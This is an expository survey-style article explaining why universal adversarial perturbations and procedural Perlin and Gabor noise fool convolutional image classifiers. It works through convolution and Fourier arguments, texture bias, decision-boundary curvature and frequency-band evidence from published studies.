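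The noise has a much lower fooling ratio than the strongest computed perturbations, and its errors are distributed differently. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that their GoogLeNet perturbation sent most classes to one of a few dominant labels. With about 80% of the Perlin patterns, by contrast, the most common wrong label covered no more than 10% of the images. Noise chosen without access to the network mostly just disrupts the correct label, while an algorithm with that access can find directions that lead many different images to the same wrong one.

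## Why does one pattern disturb so many images?

A procedural pattern contains no information about the photograph it covers or the network that will classify it. Researchers have offered five explanations, most of them compatible, for why such patterns, or universal perturbations in general, still change so many predictions. For simple patterns, the best-tested explanation is that convolution itself makes a network respond strongly to stripes of certain spacings wherever they appear. The others concern the filters that training produces, the pattern's strength as a feature in its own right, a possible bias towards texture, and the geometry of the boundaries between classes.

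### Convolution and waves

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter or kernel, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. The weights are the same everywhere, so a pattern that produces a strong response in one place does so wherever it repeats. *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (Tsuzuku and Sato, 2018) derives a result about waves from this observation.

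Take a row of 8 pixels that wraps around, so that the first pixel follows the last, and the kernel [1, 0, −1]. This kernel replaces each pixel with the difference between its two neighbours, so it responds to edges and ignores flat areas. Let the input be a wave with $k$ cycles in the row, written $w(x)=e^{2\pi i k x/8}$, the usual shorthand for a cosine and a sine together. Shifting this wave by one pixel only multiplies it by a constant, so the output is

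$$w(x+1)-w(x-1)=\big(e^{2\pi i k/8}-e^{-2\pi i k/8}\big)\,w(x)=2i\sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{8}\right)w(x)$$

The output is the same wave, multiplied by a number of size $2|\sin(2\pi k/8)|$:

| Cycles in the row ($k$) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response | 0 | 1.41 | 2 | 1.41 | 0 |

At $k=2$ the pixels are 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0, and the neighbours of every 0 differ by 2. At $k=4$, which gives the finest stripes the row can hold, the pixels alternate between 1 and −1, so the two neighbours of any pixel are equal and the kernel's output is zero.

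Any other kernel also turns each wave into a stronger or weaker copy of itself. In mathematical terms, a circular convolution is diagonal in the Fourier basis. Every input is a sum of waves, so its output is the sum of the same waves, each multiplied by its own factor. For an input of fixed total strength (the sum of its squared values), the output is therefore largest when all the strength is in the wave with the largest factor.

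The factors of successive layers multiply. Two layers with the kernel above have a factor of 4 at $k=2$ and 2 at $k=1$, while ten layers have factors of 1,024 and 32. Real layers use different kernels, so one wave's advantage over another needn't grow this fast. For colour images, the most effective input is still a single wave, with a separate strength and offset in each colour channel. Tsuzuku and Sato show that the result also holds with batch normalisation, which rescales each channel, and skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

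The factor's size doesn't depend on where the stripes fall, which would explain why an attacker can pick a procedural pattern's seed at random. The attacker doesn't need the exact frequency either, because a small kernel responds similarly to similar frequencies. On a row of 224 pixels, the kernel above responds most strongly to a wave with 56 cycles, and its response to a wave with 50 cycles is still 98.6% as strong. Gabor noise, which concentrates its strength around one frequency, should therefore work nearly as well as a pure wave.

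### Where the argument breaks down

Between the convolutions, a real network applies nonlinear steps, most often one that sets negative values to zero. Such a step turns a single wave into a mixture of frequencies, and the response to the image and pattern together is no longer the sum of the responses to each. Tsuzuku and Sato accepted that the linear approximation may not hold well in deep networks, and expected only that single waves would still disturb the hidden layers a great deal. Real networks also usually surround the image with zeros instead of wrapping it around, although this mainly affects the borders.

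Striding causes a different problem. A layer with a stride of 2 keeps only every second output. On the 8-pixel row, cosine waves with 1 and 3 cycles have identical values at the pixels such a layer keeps, so they are indistinguishable to the next layer, and the most effective input may be a mixture of the two. The mixture contains only a few waves for a single strided layer, but more over a whole network. ResNet-50 reduces a 224-pixel image to a 7-by-7 grid, a factor of 32 in each direction, so up to 32² = 1,024 waves can merge, and the theory then hardly restricts what the best pattern looks like.

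The argument does not cover max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small block. Tsuzuku and Sato suggest that max-pooling made LeNet and DenseNet less sensitive than other networks in their tests. VGG, whose standard design has five max-pooling layers, does not fit this suggestion well. On CIFAR-100, a 100-class dataset related to CIFAR-10, a single wave changed 95.8% of VGG's predictions, the highest figure in the test.

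Even for a purely linear network, the argument is about the disturbance in a hidden layer, which does not necessarily change the label. It also does not establish which frequency is most effective, because that depends on the network's learned weights.

### A single wave as an attack

To find out whether the result carries over to real networks, Tsuzuku and Sato added one wave at a time to a batch of images and recorded the fooling ratio for each frequency. For ImageNet they averaged the results over four networks, picked the frequency with the highest average and used that one wave against all four. They also tried a version that keeps only the wave's sign, so that every value changes by the full budget. These are the fooling ratios at ε = 10, in %:

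| Pattern | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 8.2 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| Single wave | 34.6 | 38.7 | 49.7 | 36.8 |
| Single wave, signs only | 44.1 | 40.1 | 53.3 | 39.5 |
| Best published universal perturbation | 45.5 | 49.7 | 64.8 | 56.0 |

Random noise changed only 14.9% to 19.7% of predictions even with the budget doubled to 20, so the smaller size of its changes doesn't explain the gap. At the same budget, random noise makes smaller changes on average than the waves do because it takes values throughout the permitted range.

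The last row shows perturbations that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had computed from other trained networks. Tsuzuku and Sato trained their own four networks and, for each, report the published perturbation that worked best. These perturbations would probably be stronger on the networks they came from. Still, a wave defined by just two numbers, its horizontal and vertical frequencies, had between 71% and 97% of the effect of a transferred perturbation.

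The wave's fooling ratios are also similar to those of random Gabor noise, whose median on ResNet-50 was 46.8% with a budget of 12. The patches and random positions of Gabor noise may therefore contribute little. However, the theory, taken strictly, predicts that a pure wave is the best pattern, and Perlin noise doesn't fit this well. Its bands vary in spacing and direction, so its spectrum is more mixed than that of single-direction Gabor noise, yet it was stronger than Gabor noise on Inception v3. The nonlinear steps that the theory ignores may be responsible, or the parameter ranges may have favoured Perlin noise.

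On the smaller datasets, hundreds of different frequencies disturbed the same network. Each frequency is a direction at right angles to the others. In contrast, changing a single pixel by the full 255 levels changed almost no predictions.

As a control, Tsuzuku and Sato trained a multilayer perceptron, a network that connects each unit to every pixel instead of sliding a filter across the image. In most cases it had no sensitive frequencies, even on datasets where the convolutional networks did. This is good evidence that convolution matters, but the perceptron also had only two hidden layers, so lack of convolution was not its only difference from the other networks. The control also used only small images, not ImageNet.

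Convolution alone does not make a network sensitive to these waves, and the same architecture can be sensitive or insensitive depending on what it has learned. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, waves with a budget of 30 changed at most 0.4% of predictions in three of the four convolutional networks. In the fourth, a WideResNet, they changed 90.2% of predictions, but random noise alone changed 55.8%. Tsuzuku and Sato suspect that networks can learn the relevant signal better from MNIST because it is so easy and uniform.

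### Filters that resemble the noise

The features that networks learn from photographs may partly explain the effect. Many filters in their early layers look like Gabor kernels, and Co and colleagues suggest that procedural noise therefore activates large numbers of them at once. They describe Gabor noise as a simple collection of low-level features and Perlin noise as a more complex mixture, which they think may be why Perlin noise is the stronger attack.

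A rough calculation shows that a pattern matching a filter changes the filter's response much more than random pixel changes of the same size. Each first-layer filter in ResNet-50 has 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 weights. Suppose they all have the same size $w$, some positive and some negative. If the pattern raises pixels by ε where the weights are positive and lowers them by ε where they are negative, all 147 products have the same sign and the response changes by $147\,w\varepsilon$. With random changes of the same size, most of the products cancel, and the typical change is $\sqrt{147}\,w\varepsilon$, or about $12\,w\varepsilon$. The matching pattern therefore has about 12 times the effect. In a real filter the weights get smaller towards the edges, so the advantage is smaller. Because the pattern's stripes repeat and the network applies the filter across the whole image, the stripes line up with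 the filter somewhere in each period.

This fits the convolution argument well, because a Gabor filter responds to waves close to its own spacing and direction, so the learned filters determine which waves have large factors. The kernel [1, 0, −1] is a very simple edge filter.

Co and colleagues found that, for any one network, the images sensitive to Gabor noise are mostly the same ones that are sensitive to Perlin noise, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.92. This overlap is indirect evidence that both kinds of noise exploit the same weakness, but it would also occur if some images were close to being misclassified under any disturbance.

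Perlin and Gabor noise also disrupt YOLO v3, an object detector trained on different photographs and for a different task than the classifiers. Three quarters of the random Perlin patterns cut its mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for finding and labelling objects correctly, by at least half. Random noise left the score at about 0.34, while at least one Gabor pattern lowered it to 0.09. The detector and the classifiers probably share similar low-level filters, because edges and stripes are useful for almost any task with photographs.

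Neither result comes from measuring the filters' responses. The term "early" also has to include layers after the first. VGG-19 is the most sensitive of the classifiers that Co and colleagues tested, but its first-layer filters are only 3 pixels wide, too narrow for a full set of stripes. A unit in its second pooling layer draws on a 16-by-16-pixel patch, which is wide enough, and the singular vectors of Khrulkov and Oseledets worked best at this layer.

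If the hypothesis is right, the weakness should spread through transfer learning, in which developers reuse the early layers of an ImageNet network for a new task and retrain only the later ones. Co and colleagues raise this as a security concern but leave it to future work to measure how much of the sensitivity these networks inherit.

### The pattern as a feature that outweighs the image

In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) compared how much an image and a perturbation each contribute to a classifier's output. Before a classifier computes probabilities, it gives each class a raw score, called a logit. They recorded all 1,000 logits of VGG-19 for an image alone ($L_a$), for a perturbation alone ($L_b$) and for the two added together ($L_c$). They then compared the correlation between $L_a$ and $L_c$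 with that between $L_b$ and $L_c$. The input whose logits correlate more strongly with $L_c$ contributes more to the output.

To check this measure, they added together 1,000 random pairs of photographs. For 445 pairs, the network gave the mixture the same label as one of the two originals. In 96% of those cases, the label came from the photograph with the higher correlation. The average correlations were 0.74 for the dominant photograph and 0.27 for the other.

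Zhang and colleagues tested a universal perturbation designed to make a classifier label every image "sea lion". The logits of the perturbed photograph correlated strongly with those of the perturbation alone and hardly at all with those of the clean photograph. By contrast, when they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of a tenth of the pixel range, the logits still had a correlation of 0.91 with the clean ones. They conclude that a universal perturbation is itself a feature, and that the photograph acts as noise added to it.

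This would explain universality, since a pattern whose effect doesn't depend on the photograph should work on almost any photograph. By contrast, a perturbation computed for one image produces logits on its own that have little to do with those of the perturbed image, because it forms a feature only in combination with that image. Zhang and colleagues also used their idea to compute targeted universal perturbations on a substitute set of photographs instead of the training data. These were about as strong as perturbations from methods that used the training data.

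The main analysis follows a single photograph, with further examples in a supplement, and all of its universal perturbations were computed from the network's gradients. An untargeted perturbation outweighed the photograph by a smaller margin than the "sea lion" one did. Procedural noise is also untargeted, and most of it probably outweighs photographs by even less. Most procedural patterns spread their errors over many labels, whereas a pattern that completely outweighed every photograph would give them all the same label.

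Two Gabor patterns from Co and colleagues show that a pattern can cause many errors without one wrong label dominating them. The first had an evasion rate of 61.8% on Inception v3 and often produced the label "window screen". The second was nearly as effective, at 58.9%, but its most common label, "quilt", accounted for few of the errors. The feature account fits the first pattern fairly well, but the second seems to weaken the correct label without favouring any particular replacement. Someone could check this by submitting each pattern on a plain grey background and computing the same correlations.

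### Texture or shape

Procedural noise is texture, so it should easily confuse a network that recognises objects mainly by their texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos and Michaelis, 2018) provides the best-known evidence of such a bias. Networks and people were shown images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. For a cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50's top prediction was "Indian elephant", with a probability of 63.9%. People mostly classified the images by shape. Training the same architecture on Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with the textures replaced by irrelevant ones, made it rely on shape instead.

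Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Robustness of Texture and Shape-Biased Models*, tested whether such training protects against universal perturbations. They didn't use procedural noise, but computed perturbations from gradients at ε = 10. The table gives evasion rates in %, with the minimum share of correctly classified images fooled in brackets:

| Source of the perturbation | ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet |
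|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 23.9 | 39.8 |
| The network under attack | 92.5 (90) | 92.4 (87) |
| The other ResNet-50 | 56.5 (43) | 48.3 (14) |
| DenseNet-121 | 66.0 (55) | 49.9 (17) |
| VGG-19 | 50.1 (34) | 44.6 (8) |

Training on stylised images makes almost no difference when the attacker computes the perturbation from the network itself. Co and colleagues conclude that such training changes which features the network is vulnerable to, without removing the vulnerability. For image-specific attacks, however, *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (2020) reports that a ResNet-50 trained on both stylised images and ImageNet is more resistant than one trained on ImageNet alone.

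The last three rows are more relevant to procedural noise, which also comes from outside the network under attack. In these rows, stylised training seems to help a great deal. For instance, the perturbation from VGG-19 fooled the ordinary network on at least 34% of the images it had classified correctly, compared with at least 8% for the network with stylised training. The true figures may be closer together, because the network with stylised training makes more mistakes that a perturbation could correct. It also has far lower accuracy to begin with. Even so, the texture account predicts that this network would resist Perlin and Gabor noise better than an ordinary one, and the transfer results are consistent with that.

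However, a good result wouldn't prove that texture bias was the cause. Training on stylised images teaches a network to ignore irrelevant textures, and *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which this training improved robustness regardless of any preference for shape.

Burgert and colleagues dispute the bias itself. In the images with conflicting cues, they point out, the "texture" also contains colours and pieces of outline, and it covers the background as well as the object. The people in the original study chose their answers from icons showing silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much of its accuracy each network kept:

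| What they removed | How | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | smoothing that preserves edges | 98% | 80% | 87% |
| Global shape | shuffling a 3-by-3 grid of patches | 97% | 83% | 94% |
| Local shape | shuffling a 6-by-6 grid of patches | 76% | 28% | 62% |

They conclude that these networks depend mostly on local shape, such as the outlines of an object's parts, and that better training reduces this dependence. But the shuffling removed more shape than the smoothing removed texture. By their measures, at nearly the same settings, smoothing left about 52% of an image's texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left about 18% of its shape. The comparison therefore makes shape look more important than it would if both losses were equal, although they report similar patterns with other kinds of filtering. Shuffling also creates false edges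 between the patches.

*Err on the Side of Texture* (Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel, 2024) uses ordinary photographs to defend the role of texture. Accuracy was up to 66 percentage points higher on images that contained the dominant texture for a class than on images with other textures. More than 25,000 pictures of nothing but texture received an object label with over 96% confidence, which is solid evidence that texture alone can produce a confident prediction.

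The accuracy gap is less convincing. Hoak and colleagues identify an image's texture by comparing the network's output for the image with its typical output for each texture. If the network mistakes a picture for a honeycomb, the method tends to assign it a honeycomb-like texture, whatever the picture contains. The method itself therefore creates some of the link between texture and error. People chose the same texture as the method in 61% of cases, compared with 25% for random guessing.

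The dispute matters less for procedural noise because Perlin bands are both a texture and a source of false outlines all over an object. Those outlines should confuse a network that depends on local shape. If the local-shape account is right, the ResNet-50 with modern training should withstand the noise better than the one with basic training.

Co and colleagues doubt that texture bias is the main cause, since it doesn't explain why such faint changes are enough to cause errors. They also argue that because YOLO v3 has to locate objects, its failures suggest a general sensitivity to perturbations rather than a texture bias. The second argument is weak because a detector could locate an animal by its fur as easily as by its outline.

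### Boundaries that curve in the same directions

The geometric explanation starts with the decision boundary, the surface in the space of all possible images where a classifier switches from one label to another. Let $r(x)$ be the smallest perturbation that takes image $x$ across this boundary, with units chosen so that $r(x)$ has length 1. *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) examines the conditions under which a single perturbation can take most images across the boundary.

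If the boundary near each image is flat, a perturbation crosses it only by moving far enough in the direction of $r(x)$. A random vector in $d$ dimensions has only about $1/\sqrt d$ of its length in any given direction, so it must be about $\sqrt d$ times as long as $r(x)$, the smallest perturbation that crosses the boundary. For an Inception v3 image, which has 268,203 values, that is 518 times as long. If the vectors $r(x)$ for all images lay in the same 100-dimensional subspace, a random vector from that subspace would need to be only about $\sqrt{100}=10$ times as long. Deep networks do have a shared subspace of roughly this kind, but it has too many dimensions to explain why universal perturbations are so small.

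A decision boundary is easier to cross when it curves around the image. Suppose that, in a flat slice through the space of images, the classifier keeps an image's label only inside a circle of radius $R$, and the nearest point on the circle is one unit from the image. Moving the image at right angles to the direction of that point takes it out of the circle after $\sqrt{2R-1}$ units, which is 3 units if $R=5$. If the boundary were flat, moving in that direction would never change the label. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues prove that if the boundaries near most images curve inwards like this along most directions of a shared subspace, then random vectors from that subspace are universal perturbations, which can be shorter when the curvature is stronger.

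They tested this on LeNet, a small network trained on CIFAR-10. They calculated the directions in which the decision boundary had the strongest average curvature near 100 images, then drew random vectors from the subspace these directions span. These vectors changed the predictions on nearly 85% of new images. The 2017 algorithm changed about as many but needed at least 2,000 images to do so. The boundary was almost flat in most other directions. The curved directions also overlapped between networks. For instance, the boundary of VGG-16 was also mostly curved along a direction computed from CaffeNet.

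This account explains why many random patterns from the right family can all succeed, as they do with Perlin noise. It doesn't predict what those patterns look like, and calculating the curvature is very slow for large images. The 85% result comes from 32-by-32-pixel images, and the ImageNet evidence consists of example cross-sections of the boundary.

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, found that networks are vulnerable along the same curved directions that they use for classification. When they kept only the components of images along a fairly small number of the most curved directions, networks often still classified the images about as well as before. Accuracy was much lower when they kept only the flattest directions. On CIFAR-10, adding one of the curved directions, which looks like faint diamond-shaped stripes, made a network classify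 a deer as a frog and had much the same effect on other images.

They also found that a class's score $F$ splits approximately into two parts,

$$F(x)\approx G(x_d)+H(x_{\text{rest}})$$

where $x_d$ is the amount of direction $d$ in the image and $x_{\text{rest}}$ is everything else. If the split were exact, adding the same pattern would change the score in a way that depends only on how much of that pattern the image already contains, not on the rest of the photograph. Whether the label changes would then depend largely on how far the correct label was ahead. This could explain why some images withstand almost every procedural pattern and others give way to nearly all of them. Procedural patterns may not lie exactly along such directions, though, and Jetley and colleagues established the split mainly on small images.

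### Which explanations conflict

The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) presents the accounts of Moosavi-Dezfooli, Jetley and Zhang together. The accounts are largely compatible, since a feature the network relies on can also be a direction in which its boundaries curve. Zhang and colleagues differ from Jetley and colleagues mainly in that they hold that the perturbation itself contains the feature and do not need to refer to curvature.

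The convolution and geometric accounts seem to contradict each other more directly, but both can be right because they concern different parts of the classifier's behavior. Tsuzuku and Sato build on the idea that networks are vulnerable because their hidden layers respond almost linearly to the input. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute universal perturbations to strong curvature in the boundary between labels.

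Reversing the sign of a regular striped pattern is the same as shifting it by half a period. A convolutional network should react in much the same way to the shifted pattern, so adding the stripes and subtracting them should have similar effects on a label's score. If the score were linear, the two effects would be opposite, so it must curve, even if the early layers respond to the stripes almost linearly. Jetley and colleagues observed this symmetry along the directions they studied, where a class's score often changed by about the same amount whichever sign the perturbation had. The curved directions may therefore consist largely of the waves that the filters amplify. Measuring how much of a Perlin or Gabor pattern lies in the curved subspace, with random speckle for comparison, would test this.

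It is still unclear how much of this sensitivity comes from architecture and how much from training. If convolution is the main cause, networks without it should be much less sensitive even when trained on the same photographs. If learned features matter more, changing the training data should change a convolutional network's sensitivity, and a network without convolutions could acquire the same weakness. The perceptron results support the first prediction, but results from the MNIST networks and the ResNet-50 trained on stylised images suggest that training data matters too.

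## Are the effective patterns really low-frequency?

For ordinarily trained networks, the evidence suggests that the effective patterns are mostly mid-frequency rather than low-frequency. These are stripes and bands finer than the broad light and shade of a photograph but coarser than speckle that changes from pixel to pixel. "Low-frequency" better describes the patterns that work against adversarially trained networks. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers measure frequency differently and put the line between low and high in different places.

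### Wide Gabor stripes, narrow Perlin bands

After the main experiment, Co and colleagues calculated how each noise parameter correlates with the evasion rate:

| Parameter | Effect of a larger value | Correlation with the evasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gabor $\lambda$ | wider stripes | at least 0.52 on all five networks, 0.90 on the adversarially trained one |
| Gabor $\sigma$, $\omega$, $\xi$ | larger patches, other directions, more directions | 0.16 or less |
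| Perlin $\phi$ | more closely spaced bands | moderately high on the four ordinary networks |
| Perlin $\Omega$ | more fine detail | moderately negative |
| Perlin $\lambda_x$, $\lambda_y$ | larger grid cells | 0.25 or less |

They concluded that low-frequency Gabor patterns and high-frequency Perlin patterns work best on ordinary networks, and that the adversarially trained network is more vulnerable to low-frequency patterns of both kinds. The object detector YOLO v3 behaved like the ordinary classifiers. Its precision, recall and mean average precision all fell as $\phi$ rose, with correlations stronger than −0.72.

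The Perlin results are mixed even on their own. Adding octaves also packs the bands more tightly, because the finer layers make the noise steeper. With four octaves of equal weight, the typical slope is $\sqrt{1+4+16+64}\approx 9.2$ times that of a single octave, so the bands are about nine times as close together. But more octaves tend to lower the evasion rate, so closer bands are not always better. Co and colleagues suggest that some effective patterns have fewer curves and less detail. Another possible explanation is that bands help only until they become too fine for the pixel grid and break up into speckle.

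A correlation coefficient measures a straight-line trend, so it can't reveal a peak. Suppose the evasion rate were highest at 40 cycles across the image. The rate would tend to rise with frequency in a set of mostly coarser patterns and fall with frequency in a set of mostly finer ones. Gabor and Perlin noise could therefore have opposite correlations even if both were most effective at the same frequency.

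The range of settings matters for Gabor noise too. In the main experiment, the stripe period $\lambda$ could be as large as the side of the image, so about 96% of the draws for a 224-pixel image had a period above 9 pixels. In the workshop study by Co and colleagues, $\lambda$ ranged only from 1.5 to 9 pixels, and it correlated weakly with the results for Inception v3 and not at all with how far ResNet-50's probabilities shifted. The strong correlation in the main experiment must therefore come largely from periods above 9 pixels. At those settings, $\lambda$ is a poor guide to the texture, since many of the patches are plain blobs.

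### From edge spacing to cycles per image

All these correlations concern edge frequency. For regular stripes, spatial frequency in cycles per image is the image's width divided by the stripe period. The widest stripes in the workshop study, described there as low-frequency, repeat every 9 pixels. On a 224-pixel image that is about 25 cycles, where the maximum is 112. This is well above the frequency of the coarsest content in a photograph.

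The workshop paper shows five examples of its strongest patterns. If $\lambda$ is the period in pixels, their stripes repeat every 2.93, 3.12, 3.46, 4.86 and 8.45 pixels, or about 76, 72, 65, 46 and 27 cycles across a 224-pixel image. Five examples are too few to locate the most effective period, but they show that stripes don't have to be wide to work.

Each Gabor pattern covers a range of frequencies around that of its stripes. Before the contrast normalisation, the Gaussian bump spreads the pattern's amplitude around that frequency with a standard deviation of about $W/(2\pi\sigma)$ cycles, where $W$ is the image's width in pixels. The pattern with 2.93-pixel stripes has $\sigma=4.78$, which gives a standard deviation of about 7 cycles around the stripes' frequency of 76.

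Converting $\phi$ to a frequency is harder for Perlin noise. In the earlier example of a row of pixels with $\phi=36$ and two grid cells across the image, the bands average 36 cycles per image. But their frequency rises to about 68 in the middle of each cell and falls almost to zero near its sides, so a single value of $\phi$ produces a broad mix of frequencies. When $\phi$ is at the top of its range, false bands make it even less informative.

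Hard edges complicate the picture less than one might expect. A wave that switches abruptly between −1 and 1 is a sum of smooth waves,

$$\frac{4}{\pi}\left(\sin x+\frac{\sin 3x}{3}+\frac{\sin 5x}{5}+\dots\right)$$

The energy of a wave is proportional to the square of its height, so the share of the energy at the $n$-th multiple of the base frequency is $8/(\pi^2n^2)$, for odd $n$. The base frequency has about 81% of the energy, the third multiple 9% and the fifth 3%. For narrow stripes, the pixel grid changes these shares because multiples above 112 cycles fold back to lower frequencies. Hard-edged stripes with a period of 8 pixels have 85% of their energy at 28 cycles and 15% at 84, while those with a period of 4 pixels have all their energy at 56 cycles.

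A hard-edged pattern has most of its energy at the frequency of its stripes, but the energy at higher multiples of that frequency isn't negligible. In a pattern of wide stripes that switches between −16 and 16, these higher multiples together have a root-mean-square strength of about 7. If a network were much more sensitive to fine detail than to coarse stripes, the edges could still account for much of the attack's effect. This matters most for attacks that keep only the sign of the noise, like the one in *Autoencoder-based Denoising Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection*.

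No one appears to have published a Fourier spectrum of the Perlin and Gabor patterns used in these attacks. Yan and colleagues say that procedural perturbations increase an image's high-frequency elements, but almost any pattern does that, because photographs have little strength at high frequencies. The best evidence about which frequencies matter comes from other perturbations.

### The argument for high frequencies

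Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Through the Lens of Deep Steganography*, argue that universal perturbations that fool a network on most images are strictly high-frequency. They computed perturbations from the network's gradients at ε = 10 and tried to make them smoother. In one test, they penalized roughness while computing the perturbation, and it fooled the network on fewer images as the penalty grew. In another, they passed the perturbation through a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, before adding it to the image, and the success rate fell again.

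These tests are fair because the filter or penalty applied while the pattern was being computed. The algorithm could therefore look for the best smooth pattern, and the result was still weaker. Filtering a finished pattern would only show that the filter had damaged it.

They also tested ordinary photographs on VGG-19. With a bandwidth of $b$, their low-pass filter keeps waves with at most $b/2$ cycles along each axis, and the high-pass filter keeps the others. They then made hybrid images from the low frequencies of one photograph and the high frequencies of another. To a person, a hybrid looks more like the low-frequency photograph. The network's accuracy, in %, was:

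| Boundary (cycles) | High part alone | Low part alone | Hybrid, label of the high part | Hybrid, label of the low part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 53.3 | 3.0 | 34.3 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 41.8 | 6.1 | 26.5 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 31.1 | 10.6 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 23.1 | 16.1 | 16.0 | 0.9 |

With the boundary at 12 cycles, the two parts are almost equally recognisable on their own, yet the high part nearly always determines how the hybrid is classified. This is strong evidence that the coarsest content has little influence when finer content contradicts it. But "high" here covers everything from about 12 cycles up. Moving the boundary from 6 to 12 cycles cuts the accuracy on the high part by more than half, so much of the useful information above 6 cycles lies between 6 and 12, far from the finest detail.

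The last test used a high-pass filter instead of a low-pass one. With a filter bandwidth of 60, a universal perturbation for VGG-19 changed 90.1% of predictions, compared with 94.4% without a filter. For four other networks, high-pass filtering lowered this rate by 0.3 to 8.3 percentage points. The published algorithm limits pixel changes before it applies the filter, so the filtered pattern may exceed the limit of 10 in places, although filtering can't increase its total energy.

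A bandwidth of 60 removes only waves with fewer than 30 cycles on both axes, which is about 7% of the waves in a 224-pixel image. Stripes that repeat every 5 pixels have 45 cycles and pass through the filter in any direction, though many researchers would call them middle-frequency. The result therefore shows that a universal perturbation can be strong without the lowest frequencies, but not that it must contain the highest ones.

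*Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* (2020) separates the two possibilities by computing perturbations for low, middle and high bands. The middle-band perturbation fooled the network far more often than the low-band or high-band one, and its fooling ratio was 0.7 percentage points higher than that of a standard universal perturbation. Combining the middle and high bands raised the ratio to 91.7%. Zhang and colleagues' results are compatible with this, since low-pass filtering removes the middle band and their high-pass filter keeps most of it.

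Random speckle is another problem for a strict high-frequency account. Its energy is spread evenly over all waves, so about 93% of it would pass the same high-pass filter. Yet speckle barely raises Inception v3's error rate, even at the full ε = 16, so high frequency alone isn't enough to make a pattern effective. The pattern probably also has to concentrate its energy in a few similar waves, as stripes do, or combine many waves in a way the network is sensitive to.

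Zhang and colleagues add that photographs with fine, repetitive detail resist universal perturbations better. When they tried to make VGG-19 label everything "red panda", they succeeded on about 40% of images in the most robust classes and 100% in the least robust. The most robust classes had patterns such as peacock feathers, whereas the least robust included plain objects such as washbasins. The photograph's own detail may interfere with the perturbation.

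Their statistics are less convincing than the examples. They ranked the 1,000 classes by attack success and by how widely the images' spectra were spread, and reported a cosine similarity of 0.68 between the two rankings. But two random orderings of the numbers 1 to 1,000 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. Unless they centred the ranks first, the figure is no evidence of a link between attack success and spectral spread.

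### Testing one frequency at a time

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, directly measured a classifier's sensitivity to each frequency. They added a single wave of fixed strength to every test image, recorded the error rate, and repeated this for other waves. The results form a Fourier heat map, in which each point stands for one wave and its colour shows the error rate.

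An ordinarily trained ResNet-50 was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Some waves cut its accuracy on ImageNet from 76% to below 30%. These waves were fairly strong. If the stated norm of 15.7 applies to each colour channel separately, as the formula suggests, they typically changed pixel values by about 18 out of 255, and by about 25 at most.

The published ImageNet map covers only the central 63 by 63 points, or frequencies up to 31 cycles along each axis. It shows that sensitivity rises quickly away from the lowest frequencies, but it doesn't show sensitivity near 112 cycles. Tsuzuku and Sato's heat maps cover the full range and show the greatest sensitivity at intermediate frequencies.

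Adversarial training changes which frequencies a network is sensitive to. Yin and colleagues compared three copies of a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, one trained normally, one trained adversarially and one trained on images with random noise. The normally trained network was again sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The other two were much less sensitive to high frequencies, but slightly more sensitive to the very lowest. When the noise had at most one cycle across the image, the normally trained network made less than half as many errors as either of the others.

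This fits the pattern that Co and colleagues found. They suspected that their adversarially trained network was more vulnerable to coarse patterns because its extra training images came from gradient-based attacks, which mostly produce fine patterns. The match is indirect, though, because Yin and colleagues' adversarially trained network classified 32-pixel images, and Co and colleagues' network was adversarially trained differently, using perturbations computed on other networks.

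Yin and colleagues also examined the spectra of image-specific perturbations. Their strength was spread evenly over all frequencies for the ordinary network, but was mostly at low frequencies for the adversarially trained one, much as in a photograph. Yin and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples aren't strictly a high-frequency phenomenon, and that an attacker who searches only low frequencies should find them easily. Zhang and colleagues see no conflict with their own claim because it concerns universal perturbations. A smooth perturbation can be fitted to the weak point of one image more easily than to the weak points of most images at once.

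### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent work still finds vulnerability across the spectrum, though almost all of it concerns image-specific attacks. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, computed perturbations at ε = 4 and measured their power in octaves, frequency bands whose upper limit is twice the lower. The power was low at the lowest frequencies and increased towards the highest octave (56 to 112 cycles).

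Part of that increase comes from adding up the power over all directions, because there are many more waves at high frequencies than at low ones. Within the circle of radius 112 in the spectrum, three quarters of the area lies between 56 and 112 cycles. A perturbation with its power spread evenly over all waves would therefore have four times as much power in each octave as in the one below, so most of its power would be at high frequencies.

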